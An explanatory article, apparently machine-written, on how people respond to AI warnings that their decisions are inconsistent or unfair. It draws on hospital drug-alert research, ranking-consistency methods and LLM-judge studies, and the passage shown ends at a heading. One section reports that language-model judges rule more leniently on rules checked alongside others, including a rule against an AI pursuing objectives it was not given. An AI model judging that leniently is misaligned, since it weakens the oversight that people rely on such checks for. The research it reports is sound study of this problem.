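# When people ignore AI warnings that their own decisions are inconsistent or unfair

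## Warnings about a person's own standards, and what hospital alerts can teach about them

An inconsistency warning is a message that a person's decision conflicts with their own stated standards or with how they treated similar cases. Software has long been able to check decisions against fixed rules. AI systems that read ordinary prose can also compare a person's written principles with their later decisions. A warning does no good if the person dismisses it without thinking, but a person who cannot reject it is no longer the one making the decision.

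Suppose an officer awards one-off hardship grants from a city fund to people who cannot cover their rent or heating, and there is never enough money for everyone who qualifies. At the start of the year she wrote down how she ranks applicants, including that need counts most. Since then she has repeatedly funded people with steady work histories ahead of people who were worse off. This week she must choose between a woman who is two months behind on her rent and has long gaps in her employment, and a man who has spent nine years at the same firm and needs a new boiler. She picks the man. Before the award goes out, a system that has compared her decisions with her note shows her a message with her sentence about need, a list of the earlier cases and an option to look at this one again.

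She might change the award, or she might rightly keep it. She might also decide that the sentence about need never quite described what she believed, and rewrite it. The right response depends largely on the kind of claim in the message.

### What a warning can claim

Some warnings report a factual error. The system might have noticed that the man already received a grant in March, when the fund allows one a year, or that the officer entered a weekly income as a monthly one. In a hospital, an alert might report that two drugs on a patient's chart interact. Anyone can check such a claim against a record or a reference work, and the answer does not depend on what the doctor cares about. People may still disagree about what to do. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) lists the reasons doctors commonly give for prescribing a drug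 despite an allergy alert, including that the benefit outweighs the risk. A doctor who gives that reason accepts the fact but rejects the advice. Both the doctor and the people who wrote the alert want the patient to get better, so they mostly disagree about how to achieve that.

The message about the boiler makes a different claim, that the decision conflicts with the officer's own stated standard. Even if it describes what she wrote and what she decided accurately, it needs a further premise, such as "if need counts most, the needier applicant should win a case like this one." The officer can deny that premise, because her sentence can be read in two ways. She may have meant that need carries the most weight but other things carry some. Suppose she scores applicants out of ten, with a weight of 0.6 on need and 0.4 on the chance that one payment will put things right. The woman gets 9 for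 need and 3 for prospects, a total of 6.6. The man gets 7 and 9, a total of 7.8, so he wins even though need counted most. But if she meant that need comes first and everything else only breaks ties, the same award clearly violates her rule.

She can also accept that her rule and her decisions conflict, and change the rule instead of the decisions. Under the strict reading, she can't consistently keep both, but logic doesn't determine which to give up. People often write down a principle before they have met the cases that test it, and they sometimes learn something from those cases.

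A warning of unequal treatment needs no written standard. Imagine that in May the officer paid a father of three whose employer had cut his hours, and in June refused another father with the same income, rent and number of children. Nearly everyone agrees that like cases should be treated alike. But no two applicants are alike in everything, so the warning depends on which differences matter, and this time whoever built the system decided that. The officer may answer that the second father's case is different because he has a brother who would lend him the money. Even if she accepts that the two men were alike in every way that matters, the comparison does not show whether she was too generous in May or too harsh in June.

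So she can reject a warning about her standards or fairness without getting any facts wrong, which makes it harder to say when she has rejected one badly.

### From order to pop-up to response

Hospitals have the longest record of experts receiving computer warnings about their own decisions. The software, called clinical decision support, checks a clinician's orders or notes and gives advice or alerts. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the 1970s and describes the traditional version as a program that compares a patient's characteristics with a store of medical knowledge and shows the result to the clinician, who decides.

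*CDS Hooks*, a technical standard from HL7, which sets formats for exchanging health data, describes the sequence in detail. When a doctor signs an order for amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, the signing is one of the events ("hooks") that can trigger a check. The record system sends the order to a checking service, along with the patient data the service needs, here the allergy list. The service should answer within about half a second. Traditional services apply if-then rules, such as issuing an alert if the list includes penicillin and the order is for a penicillin. According to Légat and colleagues, basic systems check only the allergy list and the families of related drugs, while more complex ones also consider context, such as whether the patient has taken the drug before without trouble.

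The service returns a "card" with a short one-sentence summary, a label giving the source of the advice, and an urgency grade of info, warning or critical. The card may also include a button that makes the suggested change and a list of reasons the doctor can choose from when refusing. The doctor can accept a suggestion, dismiss the card with or without a reason, or leave it alone. The record system can report an acceptance or dismissal to the service, along with the time. It sends nothing about a card the doctor never touched, partly because the doctor may still act on it later. HL7 also provides for changes that the record system may apply without showing a card or asking the doctor, in which case the software is making the decision instead of giving a warning.

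A person overrides a warning by seeing it and going ahead with the original decision anyway. Researchers have had to define overrides carefully. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, counted an override when a doctor left the order unchanged, and also when the doctor withdrew it and then gave the same patient the identical prescription within 48 hours. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, did not count a click on an "acknowledge" button as acceptance. Clinicians who see too many pop-ups learn to click the button to get past them. The grants officer could likewise click "I have reviewed this" forty times a month without reviewing anything.

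Alerts also differ in how hard they are to get past. An interruptive alert, usually a pop-up box, must be acknowledged before the user can continue working. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* describes a passive alert as an icon or flag on the screen that leaves the clinician to look for the details. Interruptive alerts can be soft stops, which the user can dismiss, sometimes after giving a reason, or hard stops, which block the action unless someone else lifts the block. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, gives the example of a hard stop that is lifted only after the doctor has consulted a pharmacist or a specialist. Hussain and colleagues left hard stops out of their review because they wanted to know what prescribers do when they are free to choose.

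None of this shows whether the alert deserved attention. For that the usual measure is positive predictive value, the share of warnings issued that are correct:

positive predictive value = correct warnings ÷ all warnings issued

If a system issues 100 warnings and 20 are correct, its positive predictive value is 20%. A doctor who heeds exactly those 20 and dismisses the other 80 has an override rate of 80% and has made no mistakes. Clinicians do override most of the alerts they receive, but that alone isn't evidence of carelessness. An override is appropriate if independent reviewers judge it correct given the facts of the case, which means they have to check the patient's record. The allergy rule may fire exactly as its programmers intended and still be useless for a patient who took amoxicillin last winter and was fine. To decide whether an alert was correct, Park and colleagues therefore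 asked whether it suited the patient's condition and helped the physician, which is a stricter test than whether the rule matched.

Instead of overriding a computer's advice carelessly, people may accept it without enough checking, which is called automation bias. In January 2026 guidance on decision-support software, the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, divides the resulting mistakes into following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. If the grants officer made the second kind of mistake, she would treat the absence of a warning as approval and stop asking herself whether a decision was fair unless the system raised it. The guidance adds that the bias is stronger in urgent situations, when people have no time to consider anything else. Partly for that reason, the agency exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device only if, among other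 conditions, clinicians can examine the basis of a recommendation and rely on their own judgment.

### Why hospitals, and where the comparison gives out

The grants officer and the doctor are in similar positions. Each has the authority to decide, knows things about the case that aren't in the database, and gets the warning in the middle of a busy day, when reading it properly means putting off something else. If warnings fail with doctors, who are trained and have strong professional reasons to avoid harm, good intentions probably won't be enough to make them work with grants officers either.

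Hospitals also provide good evidence. Their record systems store the alert, the response and what happened to the order, so researchers need not rely on doctors' memories, and reviewers can reopen the chart months later. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports randomised trials of interruptive alerts. These trials assign alerts by chance, so researchers can separate the effect of the warning from the habits of the doctors who saw it. The evidence for passive alerts is weaker because none of the review's studies of them was randomised.

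A drug alert still differs in important ways from a message about the officer's principles. The most basic difference is that questions about values often have no agreed right answer. The FDA can ask that medical software draw on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines, textbooks and peer-reviewed research. The officer has no such source for how much a steady job should count against two months of unpaid rent. In the study by Park and colleagues, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether alerts had been right by agreeing on criteria, reviewing the charts and discussing their disagreements until they reached consensus. Three grants officers could follow the same procedure and reach a consensus that a fourth would reasonably reject. This makes positive predictive value harder to interpret. One can still count how often the system described the officer's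 record accurately, but there may be no neutral panel to judge whether the pattern it described was a fault.

Warnings about a person's own standards also differ from drug alerts in what they imply about the reader. An allergy alert is about a drug and a patient, and at worst suggests that the doctor missed a line in the chart. A message that the officer's awards do not match her principles is about her, and she may take it to mean that she is a hypocrite or that she looks down on people who have been out of work. This may make people defensive and quick to find reasons why the case was special. It could just as easily lead a conscientious person to drop a sound decision because the accusation hurts. Data on drug alerts cannot settle which happens more, because those alerts involve so little personal criticism.

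Feedback is also slower, if it comes at all. A doctor who overrides an allergy alert may see a rash within days, or see nothing. Either way, the doctor learns a little about how far to trust the next alert, but not much, because many risky prescriptions do no visible harm. The officer seldom hears what happened to the people she turned down. If she did learn that the woman lost her flat, she would know that the refusal did harm. She still wouldn't know whether the warning was right, because the fund is too small for everyone and any award leaves somebody worse off. Even after years of experience, she might be no better at telling good warnings from bad ones.

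The last difference is who can object. A patient can often say "I can't take penicillin", and a pharmacist or nurse may still catch the doctor's mistake. Some patients are unconscious or confused, so this protection is far from complete. The woman with the rent arrears has less protection, because she gets a letter of refusal, never sees the man's file and can't know that the officer's note would have put her first. The man has no reason to complain, and the woman, who does, won't know if the officer dismissed a warning.

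Despite these differences, the hospital evidence should apply fairly well to questions about attention and workload, such as how people treat the fiftieth pop-up of the day. It is a much poorer guide to whether a warning about values was sound.

### Two ways to fail

Park and colleagues sorted their cases by whether the alert was right for the patient and, separately, by whether the doctor's response was right. This reveals two failures that an override rate doesn't show, described below for the grants officer.

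| | She changes the award | She keeps the award |
|---|---|---|
| **The warning is sound** | She corrects a habit that she would not defend | **Sound warning ignored:** the habit continues and needier people go without |
| **The warning is unsound** | **Unsound warning obeyed:** she gives up a good judgment to satisfy the software | An appropriate override |

Alert fatigue can lead to the first failure: people who receive too many alerts, or too many useless ones, stop responding well even to the good ones. Automation bias can lead to the second. Both can occur in the same office, where an officer might click past warnings on a busy Monday and give in to them on a Friday when she is unsure of herself.

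The obvious ways to stop people ignoring warnings tend to make them give way when they are right, and the reverse is also true. If the fund required a manager's signature before the officer could dismiss a warning, she would ignore fewer warnings. She would also give way on some occasions when she was right, because getting the signature takes an afternoon and changing the award takes a minute. Final authority here means the power to decide after hearing a warning, with a real option to reject it that doesn't take too much time or effort. An officer can lose that power in practice even if the rules still give her the decision.

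## How a system detects that decisions are inconsistent or unfair

To warn the grants officer about a decision, a system has to compare it with the criteria she wrote down, her other judgments about what matters, her past decisions, or the results for different groups of applicants. The calculations are mostly simple. Distinguishing a real conflict from a decision made for a good reason is harder, and each comparison has its own typical kind of false alarm.

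### Stated criteria against choices

The most direct check compares a person's ranking of applicants with the ranking that follows from her criteria and their weights. The system calculates each applicant's weighted total, ranks the applicants by it, and lists every pair that she ranked in the opposite order.

People seldom write down weights, and the officer's note says only that need counts most. A system can get around this by working out which weights would fit each choice. Call the weight on need w, so that the weight on prospects (the chance that one payment will put things right) is 1 − w. The woman with the rent arrears scored 9 and 3, and the man with the boiler 7 and 9, so their totals are:

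woman: 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

man: 7w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 2w

The man scores higher whenever w is below 0.75. So his award fits the note if she meant to give need a weight between 0.5 and 0.75, and conflicts with it if she meant a heavier weight or strict priority.

In February, though, she had funded a bus driver who scored 5 for need and 8 for prospects ahead of a cleaner who scored 8 and 6. The bus driver's total is higher only if w is below 0.4, which would mean prospects counted for more than need. That award conflicts with any reading of her note, so it would be better for a system to warn her about the February award than about the boiler.

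With more criteria, a computer has to search for the weights. Wall, Das and colleagues built such a program in *Podium*, because people can often say which of two things they prefer without knowing what drives the preference. The user drags some rows of a table into order, and the program finds the weights that fit that order as closely as possible. In their example, a football fan puts a favourite college team on top, and the program might give a negative weight to average points scored. The fan can then see that the ranking depends on a belief no fan holds, that scoring more points makes a team worse.

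Many ranking tools let users change only the criteria and weights, so the ranking always follows from the formula and cannot conflict with it. *Interactive Explainable Ranking*, a paper by Chao Zhang and Abe Davis that won a best-paper award at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, presents a tool without that restriction. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, users can edit the ranking, criteria and weights separately, and the tool shows where the order they want differs from the order their weights produce. A user who sees a conflict can move an item, change a weight or add a criterion, then check again.

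The tool can also use AI or a mathematical optimiser to suggest where an item belongs. In an ordinary insertion sort, a program takes one item at a time and finds its place among the items already in order. In Zhang and Davis's version, User Insertion Sort, the software proposes a place for each item and the user checks it.

Zhang and Davis tested the tool in a within-subjects study, in which the same people used both the tool and a traditional ranking tool. The results suggested that it made people's rankings more consistent and increased their confidence in them. Some differences were statistically significant, but Zhang and Davis did not "claim the results to be conclusive", because the sample was small. They also ran two case studies, one on ranking short films and one on grading open-ended student projects. In the grading study, they switched off the AI features because of privacy regulations.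 The tool could still compare a ranking with a set of weights, which takes only arithmetic, but this study provides no evidence about how well people check an AI's suggestions.

The typical false alarm comes from confusing a criterion's weight with its effect on the results. Suppose nearly everyone who applies to the fund is desperate, so need scores are all 8 or 9, while prospects scores range from 2 to 9. With a weight of 0.6, need can separate two applicants by at most 0.6 points. Prospects, with a weight of 0.4, can separate them by up to 2.8. The officer's awards will follow prospects almost entirely, even though she gives need more weight. A system that looked only for the criterion that best predicts her awards would wrongly flag her for ignoring need.

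### Judgments that go round in circles

A system can also check a person's judgments against each other, before she has decided any cases. The best-known way of doing this comes from the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s to turn comparisons into weights. The officer compares her criteria two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (far more important). Suppose she answers that need is 3 times as important as dependants, that dependants are 3 times as important as work history, and that need and work history are equally important. Her answers fill a table, in which each number shows how many times as important the row is as the column:

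| | Need | Dependants | Work history |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Need** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Dependants** | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Work history** | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

If need is 3 times dependants and dependants are 3 times work history, need should be 9 times as important as work history. She called them equal. Saaty's consistency ratio, CR, measures the size of such contradictions. It starts from the table's largest eigenvalue, λmax, a number that equals the number of criteria, n, when the answers fit together perfectly and grows as they conflict. For three criteria there is a short way to calculate it. Divide the ratio that her other answers imply (9) by the one she gave (1), and take the cube root of the result, which is about 2.08. Then:

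λmax = 1 + 2.08 + 1/2.08 ≈ 3.56

CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1) = (3.56 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.28

CR = CI/RI = 0.28/0.58 ≈ 0.48

CI is the consistency index. RI, the random index, is the average CI of tables of random answers, which is 0.58 for three criteria. A CI/RI ratio of 0 means the answers are perfectly consistent, and a ratio of 1 means they are as inconsistent as random ones are on average. The usual limit is 0.10, so the officer's 0.48 is far too high.

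The ratio shows that her answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. She could decide that need is 9 times as important as work history. She could also keep those two equal and make either dependants 3 times as important as need, or work history 3 times as important as dependants. Any of these changes would bring the ratio to zero, but they would send the money to different people.

If she changes nothing, the method still gives need a weight of about 46%, dependants 32% and work history 22%. Need then counts about twice as much as work history, although she called them equal. A system that showed her only the weights would hide this contradiction.

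The scale itself can cause a false alarm. If she thinks need is 5 times as important as dependants, and dependants 5 times as important as work history, then need should be 25 times as important as work history. But the scale stops at 9, and if she answers 9, her ratio is 0.101, just over the limit.

When several people decide together, a system needs to check the group's decisions as well as each person's. *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts* argues, using a version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's model of collective choice, that making individual judges more consistent can make their court less consistent. The same thing could happen in a grants office where Ines, Tom and Ruth vote on applicants A, B and C, two at a time. Ines ranks them A, B, C, and Tom ranks them B, C, A. Ruth's preferences are circular: she prefers B to A, A to C, and C to B. The majority still ranks the applicants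 consistently, as B, A, C. Then Ruth gets a warning, reconsiders and settles on C, A, B. All three officers are now consistent, but the majority's preferences have become circular: it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Departures from the person's own record

A system can also learn what a person usually decides, without stated criteria. It uses her past cases, including the facts she had about each applicant and what she decided, to build a model that predicts her decisions. It then flags any decision that the model rated as unlikely. The European Union's AI Act has a separate provision for this technique.

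*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes one way to build such a model. Experts judged which of 15 exercises best suited each of a series of characters. The researchers broke these judgments down into pairs of exercises, and recorded how the two exercises in each pair differed and which one the experts preferred. They then used a linear classifier, a simple machine-learning model, to find the weights on those differences that best reproduced the preferences. They did much the same with judgments from crowdworkers, which gave them a separate set of weights for ordinary people. The officer's awards have the same form, because each one puts one person ahead of another.

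Facts missing from the record cause most of the false alarms. For example, an officer might refuse a tenant a grant for rent arrears because the landlord has phoned to say he will write them off. The model has data only on the arrears, so the refusal looks like a departure from the officer's usual practice.

A worse problem is that the model treats her habits as the standard. If she has for years passed over people with gaps in their employment, the model learns to predict that. The first time she funds such a person ahead of someone with a steady job, the system flags this fair decision, even though it didn't flag the unfair ones before it.

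Some departures really are slips. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) summarises psychological research in which one person's decisions varied over time and decisions varied even more from person to person. A small fund may have too few cases to model one officer and might train the model on the whole office instead. Because officers can differ this way, the system would then often flag an officer for disagreeing with her colleagues, which doesn't make her inconsistent. The disagreement may still be unfair to applicants, whose chances depend on who opens the file, but the office would have to fix that together.

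A stricter comparison, which researchers also use to model legal precedent, needs no weights. The system flags a refusal only if the applicant was at least as strong on every recorded criterion as somebody the officer funded. Suppose she refused a family with less income, higher rent and more children than the father she paid in May. If those are the only criteria, and each counts in the expected direction, no set of weights can justify both decisions. This check raises few false alarms but misses many inconsistencies, because one applicant is usually stronger than another in some respects and weaker in others. Even a clear case may have an ordinary explanation, such as the money having nearly run out by June.

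### Outcomes across groups

An officer may be so consistently harder on one group of applicants that no single decision stands out. To detect this, a system has to calculate the difference between the groups' award rates, using the officer's decisions and a record of which group each applicant belongs to.

Suppose she decides 100 applications, 50 from people with steady work and 50 from people with gaps in their employment. She funds 30 of the first group (60%) and 20 of the second (40%). Chance alone could produce that difference. If every applicant had a 50% chance of an award, a gap of at least 20 points in either direction would still appear about 6% of the time.

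The count may also leave out something that mattered. Perhaps she funds 80% of the people whose debt one payment would clear and 30% of everyone else, whatever their work history. The same totals could then arise like this:

| | One payment clears the debt | One payment does not clear it | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady work** | 24 of 30 funded | 6 of 20 funded | 30 of 50 funded |
| **Gaps in employment** | 8 of 10 funded | 12 of 40 funded | 20 of 50 funded |

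Among people with the same kind of debt, she treated those with steady jobs and those with gaps in their work history identically. A message that she favours people with steady jobs would be a false alarm if it meant that she prefers them for their work history. But the awards may still have been unfair. People with gaps more often owe too much for one payment to clear, so her rule works against them. It may be a poor rule for a hardship fund, and someone who thinks so should argue with her about the rule, since she applied it evenly.

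Even a real disparity with no good explanation doesn't show which decisions were unfair. Suppose that exactly five of the 30 refusals among people with gaps were unfair. Those five could be any of 142,506 combinations, all with the same totals, so someone has to read the files to find them. Equal totals are also weak evidence of fairness, because five unfair refusals and five overgenerous awards in the same group cancel out. A disparity is therefore a good reason to review a batch of decisions, but not to challenge the one on the officer's screen.

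### Criteria that nobody wrote down

An apparent inconsistency sometimes means that the person used a criterion she never put into words. The officer's award to the bus driver in February makes sense only if need has a weight below 0.4. In April she funded a retired cook, who scored 9 for need and 4 for prospects, ahead of a student who scored 6 and 8, which makes sense only if the weight is above 0.57. No single weight fits both awards, so a system that uses only those two criteria will report a conflict.

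But the bus driver might be the only applicant with small children at home. If having children at home scores 10, and the weights are 0.5 for need, 0.3 for prospects and 0.2 for children, the bus driver beats the cleaner by 6.9 to 5.8. The cook beats the student by 5.7 to 5.4, and the man with the boiler beats the woman with the arrears by 6.2 to 5.4. All three awards are then consistent with one another. They also match her note, because need has the largest weight.

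According to the CHI 2026 map, Zhang and Davis designed their tool around the idea that a conflict between a ranking and its weights may mean a criterion is missing, though it may also come from unstable reasoning or a trade-off the user has not resolved.

A missing criterion can explain any apparent inconsistency, because with enough criteria, some set of weights will fit any decisions, including bad ones. A person who has just learned that she looks inconsistent also has a motive to find such a criterion. Wall and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with Podium, whose users may simply confirm the biases they started with.

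A system can help by testing the new criterion on cases that did not suggest it. If children at home mattered in February, they should have mattered in other months too, so the system could list the families with children whom she turned down. She should also be willing to add the criterion to her note, where her manager and the applicants can object to it. If she would rather not write it down because she really liked how the bus driver spoke on the phone, the warning was probably right.

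### When the checker is inconsistent

All these calculations need scores, or at least facts that a program can count. Most organisations have policies, case notes and letters instead. A language model can read those and judge whether a decision breaks a rule, but then the model's own consistency matters too.

Such models can fail the kinds of test described above. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an older open model, acted as a judge, its scores contradicted its direct comparisons 23.3% of the time, and its comparisons were circular 15.2% of the time. The researchers cut these rates to 14.9% and 4.4%, in part by using the probabilities the model assigned to every possible score instead of only the score it printed. For instance, if two applications both get a 4, the probabilities may show that one was nearly a 5 and the other nearly a 3.

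Newer models have a problem that is more directly relevant to long policies. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge whether an AI assistant had broken any of 57 rules in 500 exchanges with users. They simplified the rules from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Each model judged the rules one at a time and also all at once.

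In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the judges, found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given all 57 rules. In another case on Liao and colleagues' project page, the assistant told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this could be encouraging illegal behaviour when given only the rule against it, but called the advice safe when given the other rules as well.

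Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and nearly all the differences were toward leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on rules about style, such as being warm or creative. But all six models were also more lenient about a rule that forbids an AI from pursuing objectives it was not given.

Liao and colleagues also counted how often a model's verdict on a whole set of rules contradicted its separate verdicts on each rule, where breaking one rule counts as breaking the set. This happened in roughly 10–30% of the exchanges with two rules and in 40–80% with all 57. When the models had to give a verdict on each rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched those verdicts. The models could therefore combine verdicts correctly, but they judged the same rule differently when it appeared with other rules.

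Part of the growth with the number of rules may come from false reports adding up. If a checker that reads one rule at a time has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation of each rule, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one violation in 44% of decisions that comply with all 57 rules (1 − 0.99^57 ≈ 0.44). So a disagreement between the two methods need not mean that the verdict on the whole set was too lenient. The comparison of single rules doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence that the models judge a rule more leniently when it is checked alongside others.

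The stricter verdict isn't always right, either. Lawyers have long held that one should read a text as a whole. A grants policy, for example, might limit awards to residents on page 2 and exempt people fleeing violence on page 31. A model given only page 2 would wrongly flag an award to a nonresident fleeing violence. Liao and colleagues allowed for this by including any rule that the tested rule referred to, along with any rules about how to apply the others. They don't treat either set of verdicts as the truth. They object that a model's verdict may rest on an unstated choice about which rules give way, when the people who wrote the rules should have made that choice.

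They tried three remedies. Making the models go through the rules one by one before giving an overall verdict helped three of the six models and made two worse, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Training worked better. They rewarded Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, when its overall verdict matched its verdicts on single rules. Its rate of inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5% on exchanges it had not trained on, and it changed only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules.

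The remaining remedy was to rewrite the rules without changing the model. One AI agent revised them to remove ambiguity while another looked for cases that were still unclear. With the two best versions, 17.8% and 21.4% of 500 new exchanges went from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% went from consistent to inconsistent. Both versions included new rules about which rules take priority and which have exemptions.

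These tests concerned the replies of AI assistants, and the six models did not include the strongest ones available, so the figures for a good model reading a grants policy could be quite different. Still, it would be unwise to paste the whole policy into a model, ask whether an award complies, and rely on a yes. The fund could have the model check its most important rules separately, each with its exceptions. It could also write down which rules override which, which would help the officer too. Checking rules separately takes more queries, perhaps 57 per award for a policy with 57 rules.

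People also find it harder to notice when a system is too lenient than when it is too strict. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a trial of FeedbackWriter, a system that helps teaching assistants comment on student work by marking which rubric items the work satisfies. The assistants found it easy to correct the AI when it wrongly marked an item as missing, but had more trouble noticing when it wrongly marked one as satisfied. The researchers suggest making such systems stricter where there is a trade-off between the two errors. The grants officer would find lenient errors even harder to notice, because she sees nothing when the checker wrongly passes her award, while the teaching assistants at least had a tick on the screen to question. A stricter checker would miss fewer problems, but it would also send her more warnings about decisions that were fine.

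## How often hospital alerts are overridden, and how often the override is right

Studies have long found that clinicians override most drug alerts. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found override rates of 49% to 96% across 17 papers, and noted that many of the overrides might be justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies.

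The most recent pooled estimate comes from a November 2025 preprint, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). A smaller meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), pooled 16 studies and estimated a rate of 90% (interval 85% to 95%).

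Those intervals describe uncertainty about the average, so a hospital shouldn't expect its own rate to fall inside them. Chance explained almost none of the variation between studies in the smaller analysis. Individual rates in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

### Why the rates differ

Override rates depend partly on the clinician's specialty and the patient's history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 3 of their 75 alerts (4%), while rheumatologists overrode 64 of 112 (57%). The difference by patient history was even larger, with clinicians overriding 60% of the alerts about people who had used such painkillers before and only about 4% of the rest.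 Clinicians seem to have been judging the patient more than dismissing alerts out of habit, although the figures don't show whether their judgments were right.

Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. They suggest that override rates vary between studies partly because organisations differ in how they define interaction alerts and how seriously they take them.

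Computer logs can also miss overrides when a doctor withdraws an order and then reissues it. Park and colleagues found an override rate of 61.9% in an earlier study of their hospital's alerts that relied on logs alone. When they read charts from the emergency department and counted reissued orders as overrides, the rate was 92.9%. Of the 182 alerts in this sample that the logs recorded as not overridden, at least 155 had been overridden. Better counting doesn't account for the whole increase, because the hospital had changed its alert database between the studies and the new sample came from alerts that doctors often overrode. A grants office could make the same counting mistake if it treated every withdrawn award as a heeded warning, even when the officer later made the award again.

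An override rate also leaves out warnings that nobody saw. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, instead measured uptake, the number of times clinicians used a system divided by the number of times they could have. Average uptake was 34.2% (confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). Only 55 of the 443 otherwise eligible studies reported uptake, and the true figure may be lower if researchers are more likely to publish high uptake.

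Measured uptake also depends on what is counted. It averaged 65.6% in studies that counted the share of clinicians who had used the system at least once, and 26.1% in studies that counted individual events, such as alerts responded to. Neither figure shows whether the clinicians agreed with the advice. If the grants officer had to open a side panel to see her warnings and did so for one award in three, the system would have no effect on most of her decisions, even if she accepted every warning she read.

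### How reviewers decide that an override was right

Reviewers usually judge an override by checking the patient's chart against criteria they have written for that type of alert, based on guidelines and published research. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) did this for 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices around Boston, taking eight from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

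The overrides were judged first by the drugs involved. For some combinations, such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which together can make blood pressure drop sharply, an override counted as inappropriate whatever reason the clinician gave. By this standard, 338 of the 496 overrides (68%) were appropriate.

Then they checked whether the clinicians had done what they said they would. A clinician who overrode an alert with "will monitor as recommended" had to have ordered the test within three days for methotrexate or two weeks for digoxin. "Patient has already tolerated combination" counted only if the patient had been on the newer drug for five half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a dose). Clinicians had taken the expected action in 214 of the 338 cases, but had kept only 43 of their 121 promises to monitor.

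The share of these overrides that were appropriate is 68% if the drug combination only had to be acceptable, but 43% (214 of 496) if the follow-up also had to happen, and both definitions are reasonable. The grants officer might similarly dismiss a warning because she plans to help the other applicant from next month's budget. A reviewer would probably accept that reason on its own, but might not after looking at next month's awards.

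Among the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate varied with the type of alert, and often within a type:

| What the alert was about | Overrides judged appropriate, lowest and highest study |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Older patients | 14% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 84% |

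The allergy figures suggest that most overridden allergy alerts weren't worth sending. The interaction figures vary too widely to support such a simple conclusion. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found wide variation in the share of overrides judged inappropriate, from 3.2% to over 90%.

Two of the interaction studies reached very different results, probably because their reviewers used different criteria. Slight and colleagues judged 68% of interaction overrides appropriate, while a team led by Karen Nanji, who also worked on the Slight study, judged only 12% appropriate. Both teams studied outpatient alerts from January 2009 to December 2011, and in both studies clinicians overrode about 60% of interaction alerts. The samples differed, but Slight and colleagues deliberately picked the heaviest overriders, which should have lowered their figure if it had any effect.

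Checking whether the reviewers agreed with each other would not have revealed the problem either. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Nanji's team had a kappa of 0.89 and Slight's had 0.84, both considered excellent. Reviewers who share a set of criteria can apply it consistently and still get a result that a team with different criteria would reject.

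Reviewers agree less when the question is more open. In Park and colleagues' study, reviewers' kappa was 0.47 on whether an alert had suited the patient and helped the doctor. It was 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded appropriately, perhaps because the alert system didn't ask doctors for their reasons. Kappa can also be low even when reviewers usually agree, if one answer dominates. Two reviewers who each randomly labelled 93% of alerts wrong would agree on 87% of cases by chance, which leaves little room to do better.

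Some evidence supports the reviewers' judgments about which overrides were risky. In one intensive care study in Poly and colleagues' review, there were 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events for every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. This doesn't show that heeding the alerts would have prevented the harm, and few researchers have tested whether alerts help patients. Only five of the studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review measured clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which covers research from 1990 to the end of 2024, found eight eligible studies and describes the benefit to patients as unproven.

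### Why a lower override rate can be worse

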